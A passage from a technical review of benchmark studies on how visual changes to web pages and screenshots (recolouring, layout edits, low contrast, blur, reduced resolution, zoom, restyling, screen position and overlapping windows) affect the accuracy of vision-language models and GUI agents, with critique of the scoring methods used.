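Suppose the reference is "sell running shoes online" and every word has a weight of 1. The summary "sell trainers on the web" means the same but shares only one word with the reference, so its similarity is 1 / (√4 × √5), or 22 out of 100. "Review running shoes online" gets the purpose wrong but shares three words, so it scores 3 / (√4 × √4), or 75. Extra words also lower the score, so a summary of 40 different words that includes all four words of the reference would score only 32.

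In the first version, scores on this measure fell by 0.2 to 7.5 points after the layout edits. In the revised version, the falls ranged from 0.3 points for GPT-5 (18.5 to 18.2) to 7.5 points for Qwen-VL-Plus (49.6 to 42.1).

GPT-5's low starting score may reflect longer summaries or wording that differs from the reference. It is unlikely to mean that GPT-5 misunderstood most of the pages, because in another of the benchmark's tasks it assigned elements to the right region of the page, such as the top bar or a sidebar, 91.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for Qwen-VL-Plus.

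If a model's wording barely overlaps with the reference at the start, a worse summary also can't reduce the overlap by much. In the revised results, the four models with the lowest starting similarity (18.5 to 32.4) lost at most 1.2 points, while the other seven (34.6 to 49.6) lost 2.6 to 7.5 points. It would be better to have a person, or another model whose judgements people have checked, judge whether the two summaries describe the same purpose.

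The first version also reports self-agreement of 48% to 75% for layout. This is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues don't define in the paper when two differently worded summaries count as the same answer. Their rule could have been strict enough to count harmless rewording as a change, or lenient enough to miss a real change of meaning.

### Did the screenshots change?

It is also not entirely clear how much the edits changed the screenshots given to the models. The first version's appendix lists edits such as extra containers and hidden elements, which may leave a screenshot almost identical. In the main text, however, Liu and colleagues describe deleting, inserting and moving elements, and report checking by hand that the changes were perceptible.

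Similarity fell for all 11 models, which seems to support the main text but could also result from how the reference answers were made. If the pictures had been identical, random variation alone should have raised some scores and lowered others. But if the references came from the models' summaries of the original pages, those summaries would resemble the references more than a new set would, even if both sets described the same pictures.

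Liu and colleagues report that the PhD students agreed on the reference summaries for the revised version, which should remove this problem. However, GPT-5's starting similarity is 18.5 in both versions. New reference summaries would almost certainly have changed that figure, so this task may still use the old ones. Counting the pixels that differ between each pair of screenshots would at least show how much the pages changed.

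### A score that favours weak models

Liu and colleagues convert these drops into a robustness score, R. In the first version,

R = (20 − drop) × 5,

so a model with no drop scores 100 and one that falls by 20 points scores 0. GPT-5's drop of 0.2 on layout gives 19.8 × 5, or 99, despite its similarity of only 18.5 to the reference.

The same formula can rank a less accurate model higher on colour because it counts only the drop in accuracy. A model that never found the right button on either copy would score a perfect 100. GPT-5 dropped 6.8 points and scores 66, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B dropped 2.9 points and scores 85.5. Yet on the recoloured pages GPT-5 named the reference button 68.9% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-32B only 39.1%, so GPT-5 would be the better choice for a site that often changes its colours.

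The revised version uses R = 100 − 3 × gap, with a minimum of zero, where the gap is the absolute difference between the two scores. The formula still has the problem with low starting scores, and it now also penalises gains as much as losses. When all the buttons changed colour, Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 9.1 points, but its R is 72.7, the same as if it had lost 9.1.

On partly recoloured pages, Pixtral-12B lost 5.5 points and GPT-5 lost 6.1, so Pixtral-12B has the slightly higher robustness score. But as a share of the starting score, Pixtral-12B's drop was larger, at 15% compared with 8% for GPT-5. No single number measures both how good a model is and how much a change affects it, so the accuracy on each copy is more informative than R.

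### Why did the answers change?

Liu and colleagues base their explanations of the failures on selected examples. They say that on recoloured pages, models focused more on strong colours and less on text and structure, or misread labels that had lost contrast. After layout edits, they say, models focused on one region and described only part of the page's purpose. These explanations are plausible, but the paper does not report how many failures each one accounts for. A model that describes only part of a page after an edit may also have done so before it.

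Experiments on images of text give some independent support for both explanations of the colour failures. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026), recolouring a few emotionally loaded words changed how models judged the sentiment of a text. The models also went from reading single words poorly to reading them well over a fairly narrow range of contrast, which depended on the model and the font size. A new button colour could therefore make a label unreadable to one model while another still reads it easily.

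Colour also seems to matter more when it singles something out. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested how far models rely on evidence presented as an image. Turning all of the text red or putting it all on a yellow background had only a small effect, but doing the same to just the words that contained the answer had a much larger one. This fits the idea that a single recoloured button can attract a model when the other buttons are unchanged, though a passage of text is a much simpler image than a web page.

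### When a different button is a reasonable answer

Some behaviour that the colour test counts as failure may be sensible, since people also use colour as a cue. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) cites research on human attention which found that strong colour contrast and large size are among the main things that attract early looks and clicks. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) used software that estimates which parts of an image stand out, and found that a button's contrast with the surrounding banner was one of the strongest predictors of how much the button stood out.

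The brightest button is not necessarily the most important one. A person who reads the labels can often tell that a bright "Share" button matters less than a dull "Pay now" button, so a model that switches its answer to "Share" after recolouring has made a mistake. On a page that offers "Start free trial" next to "Book a demo", colour may be the only sign of which one the company prefers, so the right answer is unclear once the colours are random.

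The students' votes don't separate these cases, because both copies of a page share one reference answer. Even on the original pages, the best models picked the button the students chose only about 73% of the time. That could mean the models are weak or that many pages have two reasonable answers. Knowing how often the students agreed with one another would help to tell which.

### Questions with clearer answers

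Style changes seem to matter less for questions about a table or a passage, which leave less room for interpretation. *TableVista* (2026) compared answers to questions about tables drawn in different visual styles and found them very consistent. Splitting a table into separate blocks did much more harm, with GPT-5.4 dropping to 68.8% and most open models falling below 50%. A model reading a split table also has to work out which values belong together, so part of the drop may come from the harder task rather than sensitivity to appearance.

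Smaller layout changes have smaller effects. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) turned written questions into images with different widths and margins, which changed where the lines broke. Accuracy ranged from 50.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and from 49.1% to 52.1% for InternVL3.5-8B across these versions. Both models scored about 59% when they received the questions as ordinary text, so switching from text to images lowered their accuracy more than any choice of width or margin did.

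### Can models see the change at all?

*DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed models both versions of a page together and asked them to list the differences. This tests perception, not robustness, but the way the test is constructed solves the problem that some edits may not appear on the screen.

To make a pair, a program changes one CSS property of one element, such as its font weight or the roundness of its corners, and takes a new screenshot. It keeps the pair only if pixels changed inside the element's bounding box and nowhere else. Zhang and colleagues made 3,900 such pairs, evenly divided among 13 properties and three levels of difficulty. They added 500 pairs showing the same unaltered page twice, to measure how often models report differences that don't exist. The pages are imitations of real websites, which a language model rewrote to avoid copyright problems.

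The best of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified 40.7% of the changes overall and 22.7% at the hardest level. GPT-5.4 found 30.5% overall and Claude Opus 4.7 found 31.2%, and each reported a difference in only 0.4% of the identical pairs. GLM-4.6V-Flash, a small open model, found 17.1% of the changes but reported a difference in 24.2% of the identical pairs.

How often models noticed a change varied a great deal with the property edited. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed 87.0% of changes to content alignment, which move whole rows of text, while no model noticed more than 26.7% of changes to a colour gradient. The number of pixels changed had almost no relation to how often models noticed, so an experimenter can't assume that an edit will have little effect on a model just because it alters few pixels.

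A model may fail to report a change that still affects its answers. For example, it might overlook a slightly paler button in a side-by-side comparison but choose a different button when it sees the paler version alone. Researchers could test this with the same pairs by asking one ordinary question about each picture separately, using the identical pairs as the baseline for random variation. The test would cover only local edits, because the pixel check rejects any change that moves other parts of the page, as most redesigns do.

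## Tests that lower contrast, sharpness or resolution

In Liu and colleagues' low-contrast test, some labels also disappeared from the page, so contrast alone may not explain the drop in scores. A simpler method is to degrade the screenshot instead of changing the page, for example by blurring or shrinking it. This keeps the wording and arrangement the same, so the right answer doesn't change as long as a viewer can still make out the target.

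### Blurred and shrunken screenshots

*On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested three models trained to find controls in screenshots. OS-Atlas-Base-7B and UGround-V1-7B are based on Qwen2-VL, and SeeClick is based on the older Qwen-VL. The test items came from ScreenSpot-V2, which pairs phone, desktop and web screenshots with instructions that each refer to a piece of text or an icon.

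One experiment altered screenshots with random speckle, blur, random colour shifts or contrast changes. The largest drop in hit rate was about 5 points, for OS-Atlas under blur. The paper's text doesn't specify how strong these changes were, so the models may be robust to them or the changes may have been mild.

Lower resolution reduced hit rates much more. Zhao and colleagues describe the low setting as "256x784 pixels", which probably means a ceiling of 256 tokens, each covering 28 × 28 (784) pixels, since 256 by 784 would be an odd shape for a screenshot. The total is 200,704 pixels, the same as in SeeClick's 448 by 448 input. The table gives hit rates in per cent.

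| Target | OS-Atlas, high | OS-Atlas, low | UGround, high | UGround, low | SeeClick, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, text | 94.1 | 72.4 | 96.2 | 94.5 | 78.6 |
| Phone, icon | 73.0 | 41.2 | 83.9 | 70.1 | 48.8 |
| Desktop, text | 92.8 | 48.5 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 73.2 |
| Desktop, icon | 66.4 | 26.4 | 75.7 | 55.0 | 29.3 |
| Web, text | 89.3 | 43.2 | 91.9 | 65.8 | 59.8 |
| Web, icon | 78.3 | 37.4 | 78.3 | 50.7 | 22.7 |
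| Average | 82.3 | 44.9 | 86.8 | 70.2 | 52.1 |

UGround lost less than 2 points on phone text but 26 on web text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that phone interfaces are easier because their design is simpler. Letter size could also explain the difference. Under a 256-token ceiling, a monitor-sized screenshot shrinks to 588 by 336 pixels, so a 16-pixel letter ends up about 5 pixels tall. On a phone screen laid out as 390 by 844 units, a 16-unit letter would still be about 12 pixels tall.

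Some of the loss may be due to unfamiliar image sizes rather than poor legibility. With the same number of pixels, OS-Atlas did worse than SeeClick, whose base model always works at that size, perhaps partly because OS-Atlas rarely processes such small images. Shrinking each screenshot and then enlarging it to its original size would test this, since the model would get its usual number of tokens but less detail.

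Zhao and colleagues didn't test people, who also lose fine detail when a picture shrinks. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) tested ten people on pictures that each contain two texts, one drawn in outlines and one in shading. They read 99.7% of the outlined texts at 512 by 512 pixels but none at 64 by 64, where they could still read 98.7% of the shaded texts. Zhao and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about how much a low token ceiling harms performance than about whether models are more fragile than people. The team also ran optimised pixel attacks, which succeeded more often at low resolution than at high.

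In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) shrank the screenshots given to agents in OSWorld's 369 desktop tasks from 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to 960 by 540. The success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell from 24.2% to 11.7%, and that of the larger UI-TARS-72B-DPO from 22.4% to 14.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 8.1% to 7.0%, a difference of about four tasks.

Sun and colleagues report that clicks landed away from their targets. Poor legibility could cause this, but so could mismatched coordinates. If a model points to the middle of the reduced screenshot, at (480, 270), the software has to double both numbers before it clicks on the full-size screen. Otherwise the click lands in the upper left of the screen, however well the model read the labels. Unless the software made that conversion, the drop is weak evidence about the effect of legibility.

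### Seeing a control but missing it

A model may also recognise a control in a coarse image but click slightly off target. *GUI-Lens* (2026) explains the low scores of several models this way. They did much better when software zoomed in on the target in stages: GLM-5.3-Flash rose from 18.3% to 77.5% correct clicks, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 26.6% to 72.9%. The software also supplied the text of recognised labels along with coordinates, so the improvement can't be attributed to zooming alone.

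*MEGA-GUI* (2025) isolates the effect of enlargement better. It took crops about 1,000 pixels across from the 1,581 tasks of ScreenSpot-Pro, another grounding benchmark, and enlarged them threefold before passing them to UI-TARS-72B. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points with the original instructions and by 2.3 with reworded ones. Enlarging a crop adds no new detail, so the model apparently could not use some of the information in the crops at their original size.

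Cropping also removes the rest of the screen, which can affect accuracy. *ScaleDiag* (2026) found that adding irrelevant interface content around a target lowered most models' accuracy even when the target stayed the same size. Cropping helped most when it kept between 6.25% and 25% of the screenshot's area, and it generally hurt accuracy on targets that already filled more than 2% of the screen. A gain from zooming in therefore reflects more than the accuracy the model lost to low resolution.

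### How pale is too pale?

*Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, which also tested question answering, provides the most direct evidence on pale text. Four open models answered questions about 100 short passages shown as images, with the text in one of six greys on a white background. In one condition, a wrong word related to the answer stayed black. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that included that word. The contrast ratios come from the formula given earlier.

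| Grey value (0–255) | Contrast with white | IDEFICS2-8B | LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-Mistral-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9:1 | 24 | 19 | 27 | 4 |
| 16 | 19.0:1 | 23 | 19 | 25 | 4 |
| 64 | 10.4:1 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 4 |
| 128 | 3.9:1 | 27 | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| 192 | 1.8:1 | 32 | 22 | 24 | 5 |
| 240 | 1.1:1 | 36 | 25 | 27 | 6 |

IDEFICS2's errors rose clearly only below W3C's minimum contrast of 4.5:1, but its results are hard to interpret. Its answers, like those of the two LLaVA models, had almost no overlap with the correct ones (about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the greys). The paper attributes this to poor reading, but long answers could also be responsible, since extra words lower the overlap and make the black word more likely to appear by chance.

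Qwen2-VL-7B had a much better overlap of 0.745, and the black word rarely misled it. It may still have failed to read the palest text, because the table counts only one kind of mistake. Its overlap rose to 0.828 when the correct answer was the part in black, so it had missed some answers when they were in grey. The study did not test people, and its published overlap scores are averages over all six greys, so they don't show the contrast at which the model started to fail.

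Less extreme colour choices may make little difference. *PsOCR* (2025) tested how well models transcribe images of text in Pashto, a language with relatively little training data. Accuracy did not vary significantly with the theme or the text and background colours. It did vary with font size, although Gemini's accuracy stayed high at all sizes. All the colour pairs may have been readable, and errors in an unfamiliar language could have hidden a small effect of contrast.

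Vision researchers measure the faintest pattern that a person can detect, and Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied the same method to eight small open models. They generated images of random noise and filtered each one so that its light and dark patches were of roughly one size. The contrast took 160 values from 0 to 0.8, on a different scale from W3C's ratio. The models had to say whether they saw a pattern. For each patch size, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at contrast c,

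P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β),

where α and β are chosen to fit the data. The threshold is the contrast at which the model says "yes" half the time, or α × (ln 2)^(1/β), and sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold. A model that needs a contrast of 0.02 has a sensitivity of 50.

People are most sensitive to patterns that repeat about every 11 to 16 pixels at the scale of these images. No model matched the human sensitivity curve in both shape and level, and correlations with that curve ranged from 0.31 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.86 for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The models were mostly less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, and some were more sensitive to fine ones. Letter strokes two pixels wide with two-pixel gaps repeat every four pixels, which makes them a fine pattern, so these results give no reason to expect that models need darker text than people do.

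Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tried 25 wordings of the question, and the models' answers also varied with the wording. Some of the apparent sensitivity to contrast may therefore reflect a tendency to answer "yes".

*Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. The researchers lowered the contrast of 50 photographs in 50 steps. At the last step, black and white turn into two mid-greys with a contrast ratio of about 1.5:1. They asked 16 open models whether two versions of a photograph differed noticeably in contrast. From level 10 upwards, people noticed a change of 1.4 to 2.9 levels, but in each range of ten levels the models on average reported a difference only 11% to 17% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported one 89% to 97% of the time, but it probably just tends to say "yes", because it also reported a difference 75% of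 the time between levels 0 and 5, where people noticed none. Pairs of identical pictures, like those that Zhang and colleagues used for web pages, would have shown this directly.

### From a faint letter to a wrong click

An agent told to click "Save" on a toolbar may click "Share" instead if the labels are pale or very small. The vision encoder first multiplies the pixel values in each patch by fixed weights and adds the results. Halving the difference between a letter and its background halves the letter's contribution to the sum, though later layers may partly compensate. If the resulting tokens carry too little information to distinguish the letters, the language model may fill in a likely but wrong word and give the coordinates of the wrong button.

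Shrinking a picture has much the same effect on thin strokes as lowering its contrast. Under a 256-token ceiling, a monitor-sized screenshot shrinks by a factor of 3.2. A black line one pixel wide on a white page then blends with the white beside it and becomes light grey, with a contrast ratio of about 2.2:1. Blur also spreads thin strokes into their background.

Researchers have measured parts of this chain, mostly with images other than interfaces. Chen and colleagues compared the encoders' outputs for original and faded photographs. The output at level 10 was slightly closer to the original's than the output at level 5 was, although people could already see the change at about level 6. But an overall similarity score cannot show whether the details of small letters survived.

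*When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied text hidden in the broad light and dark areas of a picture, which people can read by squinting. The models' internal representations contained a coarse trace of the text, but when the researchers averaged them over the whole image, they could recover little about which letters it contained. They could recover more by looking only at the text region or by removing fine detail from the picture. Blur can therefore make this kind of text easier for a model to read, though it would probably make a small button label harder to read.

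Stronger evidence links degraded images to wrong answers. *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 lists of invented facts, each with a two-digit number, and asked for one of the numbers. Both models answered all 20 questions correctly when the facts were typed and when they were shown in a legible image, but only three to five when the image was degraded. The questions were the same each time, so the models must have failed to read the numbers.

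Milder damage often has no effect. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash copied 167 of 170 diagrams exactly from clean images and all 170 on a repeat. It copied 165 and 167 at two strengths of blur. JPEG compression, which discards detail to make a file smaller, significantly reduced the number to 153 at quality 30. At quality 10, which discards more detail, the model copied 160, so the amount of detail lost seems to be a poor guide to the number of errors.

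The last link, from a misread label to a wrong click, is still an inference, because Zhao and colleagues measured only the degraded screenshot and the final click. The model could have read the label correctly but placed the click badly, or chosen another control that was easier to see. Reading a text correctly also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it correctly. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, models transcribed passages from images almost perfectly but still used them differently from the same passages supplied as text. An experimenter could ask the model to click the target and read out its label on each degraded screenshot. If misreading is the main cause, the model should also misread the labels of most targets it fails to click.

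### One pale button

When a whole screenshot fades, each button stays roughly as prominent relative to its neighbours. When a designer makes only one button pale grey, that button has less contrast and also stands out less than the buttons around it. A model might handle a faded page but overlook a single pale button because the others stand out more, so we can't use tests on whole images to predict how it will handle such a design.

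There seems to be no published interface test that lowers the contrast of one control, keeps its hue and size fixed, and measures whether a model can still find it. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lowers the contrast of buttons, borders and icons to less than 3:1, but the model's task is to report the flaw. *Affora* (2026) varies visual design while keeping an agent's task the same, and concludes that its results do not justify ranking visual styles by how well they suit agents.

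The missing experiment could use the format of *ColorBench* (2025), which uses the same question for a picture and nine copies with altered colours. Each web page would have nine copies in which only the contrast of the target button's label changes, falling in steps from about 12:1 to 1.1:1. Models and people would try to click the button in every copy. A second series, with the whole page faded by the same steps, would show how much the button's prominence relative to the rest of the page matters.

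## Finding a control after zooming, restyling and reordering

A user who zooms out, or a company that changes its site's theme, alters the page itself rather than just resizing the screenshot. A model then has to find the same control at a new size, in a new colour or in a new place. Wang and colleagues test this in GUI-Perturbed, released in April 2026, using 390 steps from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites.

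### From a saved page to a test item

Each Mind2Web step consists of a saved page, an action such as a click, and the element the action applies to. For every step, a program produces four versions of the page.

It first opens the saved page in a browser and either leaves it unchanged or makes one of three changes. The zoom version scales the page to 70%. The small-text version multiplies every font size by 0.8, with a minimum of 11 pixels. The style version applies a randomly chosen visual theme and shuffles the order of elements.

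The program then finds the target on the altered page and records its new bounding box. It also finds the nearest other control and works out whether the target is above, below, left or right of it. It then fills in two templates, a direct instruction that names the target ("Click on 'Submit' button") and a relational instruction that gives the target's position relative to its neighbour ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). Finally, it takes the screenshot.

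*Domain Randomization for Computer Control* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues) describes the program as also removing elements from pages, but the published algorithm has no such step. If some style pages do lack elements, a model has fewer wrong controls to click on those pages.

The three models tested have 7 billion parameters each. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B after extensive further training on interfaces, and GTA1-7B is UI-TARS-1.5 after reinforcement learning that rewarded clicks on the right element. Each model did every item twice, once writing out some reasoning first and once answering directly. Three models, two kinds of instruction and two reasoning modes give 12 comparisons of 390 pairs for each change, or 4,680 pairs in total per change.

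### What each change did

The paper reports how many pairs got worse or better for each model, but it combines direct and relational instructions. Its percentages are precise enough to calculate the separate counts shown here for each instruction type.

| Change | Instruction | Worse | Better | Flip rate | Net drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | Direct | 193 | 91 | 12.1% | 4.4 |
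| 70% zoom | Relational | 292 | 150 | 18.9% | 6.1 |
| New style and order | Direct | 141 | 90 | 9.9% | 2.2 |
| New style and order | Relational | 237 | 230 | 20.0% | 0.3 |
| Smaller text | Direct | 73 | 75 | 6.3% | −0.1 |
| Smaller text | Relational | 194 | 158 | 15.0% | 1.5 |

Zooming out lowered performance the most. In total, it made 485 pairs worse and 241 better, a net drop of 5.2 points, and the drop was significant in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Restyling made 378 pairs worse and 320 better, and one of its 12 tests was significant, about what chance would produce. Smaller text made 267 pairs worse and 233 better, and none of its 12 tests was significant.

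The small-text change is much milder than the zoom. A 12-pixel label shrinks to 8.4 pixels at 70% zoom, but only to 11 pixels in the small-text version, which also leaves icons at their original size. The result is reassuring about slightly smaller text, but it doesn't cover text as small as the zoom produces.

The next table gives hit rates in per cent at normal size and at 70% zoom, averaged over the two reasoning modes.

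| Model | Direct, normal | Direct, 70% | Relational, normal | Relational, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 83.6 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 | 84.9 | 35.0 | 29.6 |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 | 89.2 | 65.8 | 57.8 |

GTA1 is by far the most accurate of the three models on relational instructions, but it also lost the most accuracy on them when the page was zoomed. It dropped 7.9 points, compared with 5.4 for UI-TARS-1.5 and 4.9 for Qwen2.5-VL, so its higher accuracy evidently did not make it more stable. I would not read much into the order of these drops, because each has an uncertainty of about 3 points either way. The order also changes when the drops are measured as a share of the starting score, with UI-TARS-1.5 losing 15%, GTA1 12% and Qwen2.5-VL 11%. GTA1 is still the best choice of the three because it does better on zoomed pages than the others do on normal ones.

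### Why restyling flips so many answers and hardly moves the score

Restyling changed the outcome of 698 pairs, or 14.9%, almost as many as zooming did (15.5%). But restyling helped in some pairs and hurt in others, and these effects mostly cancelled out. A new theme can make a faint button easier to see or a clear one harder to see, and shuffling can move a control to a place where the model does better or worse. Zooming out makes every control smaller, so it is much less likely to help.

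Two-thirds of the flips under restyling came from relational instructions. The program writes these instructions to fit the altered page, so their wording can differ between the two copies. Suppose "Submit" is to the right of "Cancel" on the original page and the shuffle puts it to the left of "Help". The instruction then changes from "Click on the button to the right of 'Cancel'" to "Click on the button to the left of 'Help'", which is also correct but is a different question. Wang and colleagues also found that models did better with "right" than with "left" or "above", so a new direction alone could change the outcome.

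A fair comparison could use only pages where the nearest neighbour and the direction stay the same. The zoom pairs are probably less affected, because scaling everything evenly leaves the same neighbour nearest unless the layout changes to use the extra room.

Direct instructions avoid this problem because they name the target. With these instructions, the models did somewhat worse on the restyled pages, with 141 answers changing from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right. All three models lost accuracy, by between 1.3 and 2.8 points. If the 231 changes were independent, McNemar's statistic would be 10.8 and p about 0.001. But they aren't independent, because each page appears six times, once for each combination of model and reasoning mode. If all six answers always changed together, the evidence would amount to only about 38 independent changes and the statistic would fall to about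 1.5, far from significant. The true strength of the evidence is somewhere between these two cases. It would therefore be too strong to conclude that restyling has no effect, even though only one of the 12 separate tests found an effect.

The drop also doesn't show whether the theme or the new order mattered. Testing them separately would require two more copies of each page, one with only the new theme and one with only the new order.

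Some flips would have happened without any change to the page. The paper's appendix includes a second set of results for the unmodified UI-TARS-1.5, in which zooming made 162 pairs worse and 76 better, compared with 169 and 79 in the first set. If these come from a separate run, the net drop is fairly repeatable. The totals don't show how many individual answers changed between the two sets, which is the figure needed to interpret the flip rate.

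### "The button above 'Email'"

Changing the instruction lowered scores more than any change to the page did. On the original pages, GTA1 lost 27.1 points, Qwen2.5-VL 41.9 and UI-TARS-1.5 56.0 when the instructions switched from direct to relational. UI-TARS-1.5 was better than its parent model at finding named controls but worse at finding ones described by position. Wang and colleagues suspect that its training taught it to match names at the expense of spatial understanding. But the models also received different prompts and gave their coordinates in different formats, so training may not account for the whole difference.

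Wang and colleagues also looked through failures by hand and sorted them into eight types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Click region error | The model picks the "Done" button but clicks the wrong part of it |
| Location hallucination | It describes the "Notifications" entry and its neighbours correctly, then clicks somewhere else |
| Spatial reasoning error | It names the link to the left of "Side effects" but clicks one to the right |
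| Goal hallucination | Told to click the button above a date, it decides that the user wants to save a favourite |
| Instruction misinterpretation | Told to click "Egypt", it goes for the dropdown arrow next to the word |
| Text matching bias | Told to click the "First Name" text box, it clicks the label |
| Visual confusion | It mistakes a light-coloured button for a search box |
| Reasoning drift | It writes that the "Verizon" image is at the bottom of the product details, then clicks an unrelated image at the bottom of the screen |

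They call spatial failures (the first three types) the most common but give no counts. The examples don't show whether a change in appearance caused each failure, and several could happen on any page.

As the list shows, a model can miss on a relational instruction even if it understood "above" or "left". To try to separate misunderstood relations from other causes of a miss, Jahin and Parvez (2026), in *GUI-Primitives*, kept the screenshot fixed and changed the relation in the instruction, for example from "left of" to "right of", so that a different control became the correct answer. Across 994 items and 19 models, clicks missed both controls 60% to 92% of the time, depending on the model. Clicks that landed on one of the two controls were correct 82% to 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, nearness and position in a list. They were no better than chance for inside versus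 outside a panel and for visible versus hidden controls.

Most of those failures therefore happened before the relation mattered, when the model could not locate either candidate. Marking the two candidates raised GPT-5's accuracy from 30% to 87%. This fits the idea that pointing is the weak step, but it is not a practical fix because someone has to know the candidates in advance. About 70% of the items use artificial screens, so the proportions may differ on the real web pages in GUI-Perturbed.

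### Memorised positions or fewer pixels?

Wang and colleagues think the zoom result occurs because the models have memorized where controls usually appear at normal size, and zooming moves the controls. They report that after zooming, models sometimes clicked whatever now occupied the target's old position.

One simpler explanation is that zooming out makes controls smaller in the image. At 70% zoom, a button of 100 by 30 pixels shrinks from about four tokens' worth of picture to two, even though the experiment's limit of 16,384 tokens per image would not have shrunk an ordinary screenshot. Another is that more of the page may come into view, which adds wrong controls to choose from. In an example that Wang and colleagues published separately, UI-TARS-1.5 found the "View Deal" button for a particular flight at normal size but clicked a fake "View Deal" button in an advert after the zoom.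 It may have relied on position or failed to read the small print that distinguished the flight from the advert.

*ScaleDiag* gives a rough idea of when size matters. It took targets that models missed on the full screen and cropped the screenshot ever more tightly around them. Among the targets that models found after cropping, the median target filled 0.32% of the picture when it was first found. The 100 by 30 button fills about 0.14% of a monitor-sized screenshot, and 0.07% after the zoom. Both values are below that median, so halving the button's pixels could plausibly matter, although cropping also removes competing controls, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

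The two explanations predict different misses. If the page shrinks towards its top left corner, a button centred at (1000, 500) moves to (700, 350). A model that relies on memory should click near (1000, 500), while a model that can't read the label might click any button that looks similar. Wang and colleagues don't count how many misses landed near the old position, so we can't tell from their observation how much of the drop is due to memory.

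#### Moving a control without shrinking it

Moving the target while keeping its size fixed is a cleaner test of the effect of position. In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) pasted an icon into ten large screenshots at every point of a 40 by 40 grid. They used three versions of the icon, which made 48,000 items. All five models had weak regions, which the paper calls blind zones, and these differed between models. UI-TARS-1.5 found the icon less than 80% of the time in 63% of the grid cells, and GTA1 did so in 46%. Both were weakest towards the right of the screen.

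Li and colleagues then marked the worst fifth of the grid for each model as its weak region and turned to ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses real instructions and professional desktop software. They slid each screenshot sideways or up and down, wrapping whatever left one edge around to the opposite edge. This changed the target's position but not its size or instruction. Moving targets into a model's weak region lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, with drops of 30.2 for GTA1 and 28.8 for UI-TARS-1.5. Moving targets out of it raised accuracy by 8.1 points on average.

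A screenshot cut and rejoined in this way looks odd, which alone might confuse a model. To check, Li and colleagues also made shifts that kept the target on the same side of the boundary. These changed accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 points on average, so the odd appearance had little effect.

Position clearly matters, even when no pixels are lost. The results fit better with a model pointing accurately in some parts of the screen and poorly in others, whatever the control is, than with it memorising where each control belongs. If it had memorised positions, almost any move should hurt its accuracy, but the control shifts, which stayed within the stronger region, had little effect. Uneven accuracy across the screen would also help to explain the flips under restyling, because a random shuffle moves some targets into weak regions and others out of them.

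Position bias doesn't obviously explain the zoom result, because zooming out generally doesn't push controls to the right, where UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1 are weakest. I think the loss of pixels is more likely to be the main cause. However, models may rely more on remembered positions on web pages, which have more predictable layouts than professional software.

Weak regions may come from gaps in training data, since menus and toolbars sit in some parts of the screen far more often than in others. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial examples that left out a range of horizontal or vertical positions, it still scored 94% to 95% on a test that covered the whole screen. When they left out one rectangular patch instead, it scored 77%. The experiment shows that gaps can cause weak regions, but not that they caused the ones in existing models, whose training data is mostly private.

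### Windows on a crowded desktop

On a desktop computer, the layout around a control changes when the user opens another window. *WinDeskGround* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2026) simulates this by pasting real window screenshots onto a 2,560 by 1,440 pixel Windows 11 wallpaper. It starts from 585 windows and 1,356 instructions, and a program determines the rest of each desktop image.

It places the target window where that kind of program usually goes, for example a browser near the middle and a chat program towards the edge. It then adds other windows, up to 15 in all. To include look-alikes, it compares controls' text descriptions and prefers windows with a control similar to the target, such as a second "Login" button. Finally, it positions the other windows so that a chosen share of the target, at least 30%, stays visible.

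When Zhao and colleagues changed one factor at a time, the number of windows made little difference. UGround, UI-TARS-1.5 and InfiGUI-G1, another 7-billion-parameter grounding model, stayed 70% to 80% accurate with up to 12 windows on the screen. Look-alikes also had little effect, but the program kept them behind the target window in this test, which made them easier to ignore. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the problem. In one failure, UGround was told to click a "Like" button in the front window but clicked an identical icon in the background.

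Covering part of the target was far more harmful. The same three models scored above 75% when the target was fully visible and below 20% when only 30% to 50% of it was visible. In a second experiment, all three factors increased together over five levels of difficulty. The table gives InfiGUI-G1's accuracy on levels 2 to 5 and the share of target boxes judged accurate in a human check.

| Level | Windows | Target visible | InfiGUI-G1 accuracy | Accurate target boxes |
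|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4–6 | 80–90% | 61.6% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 6–9 | 70–80% | 44.9% | 97.4% |
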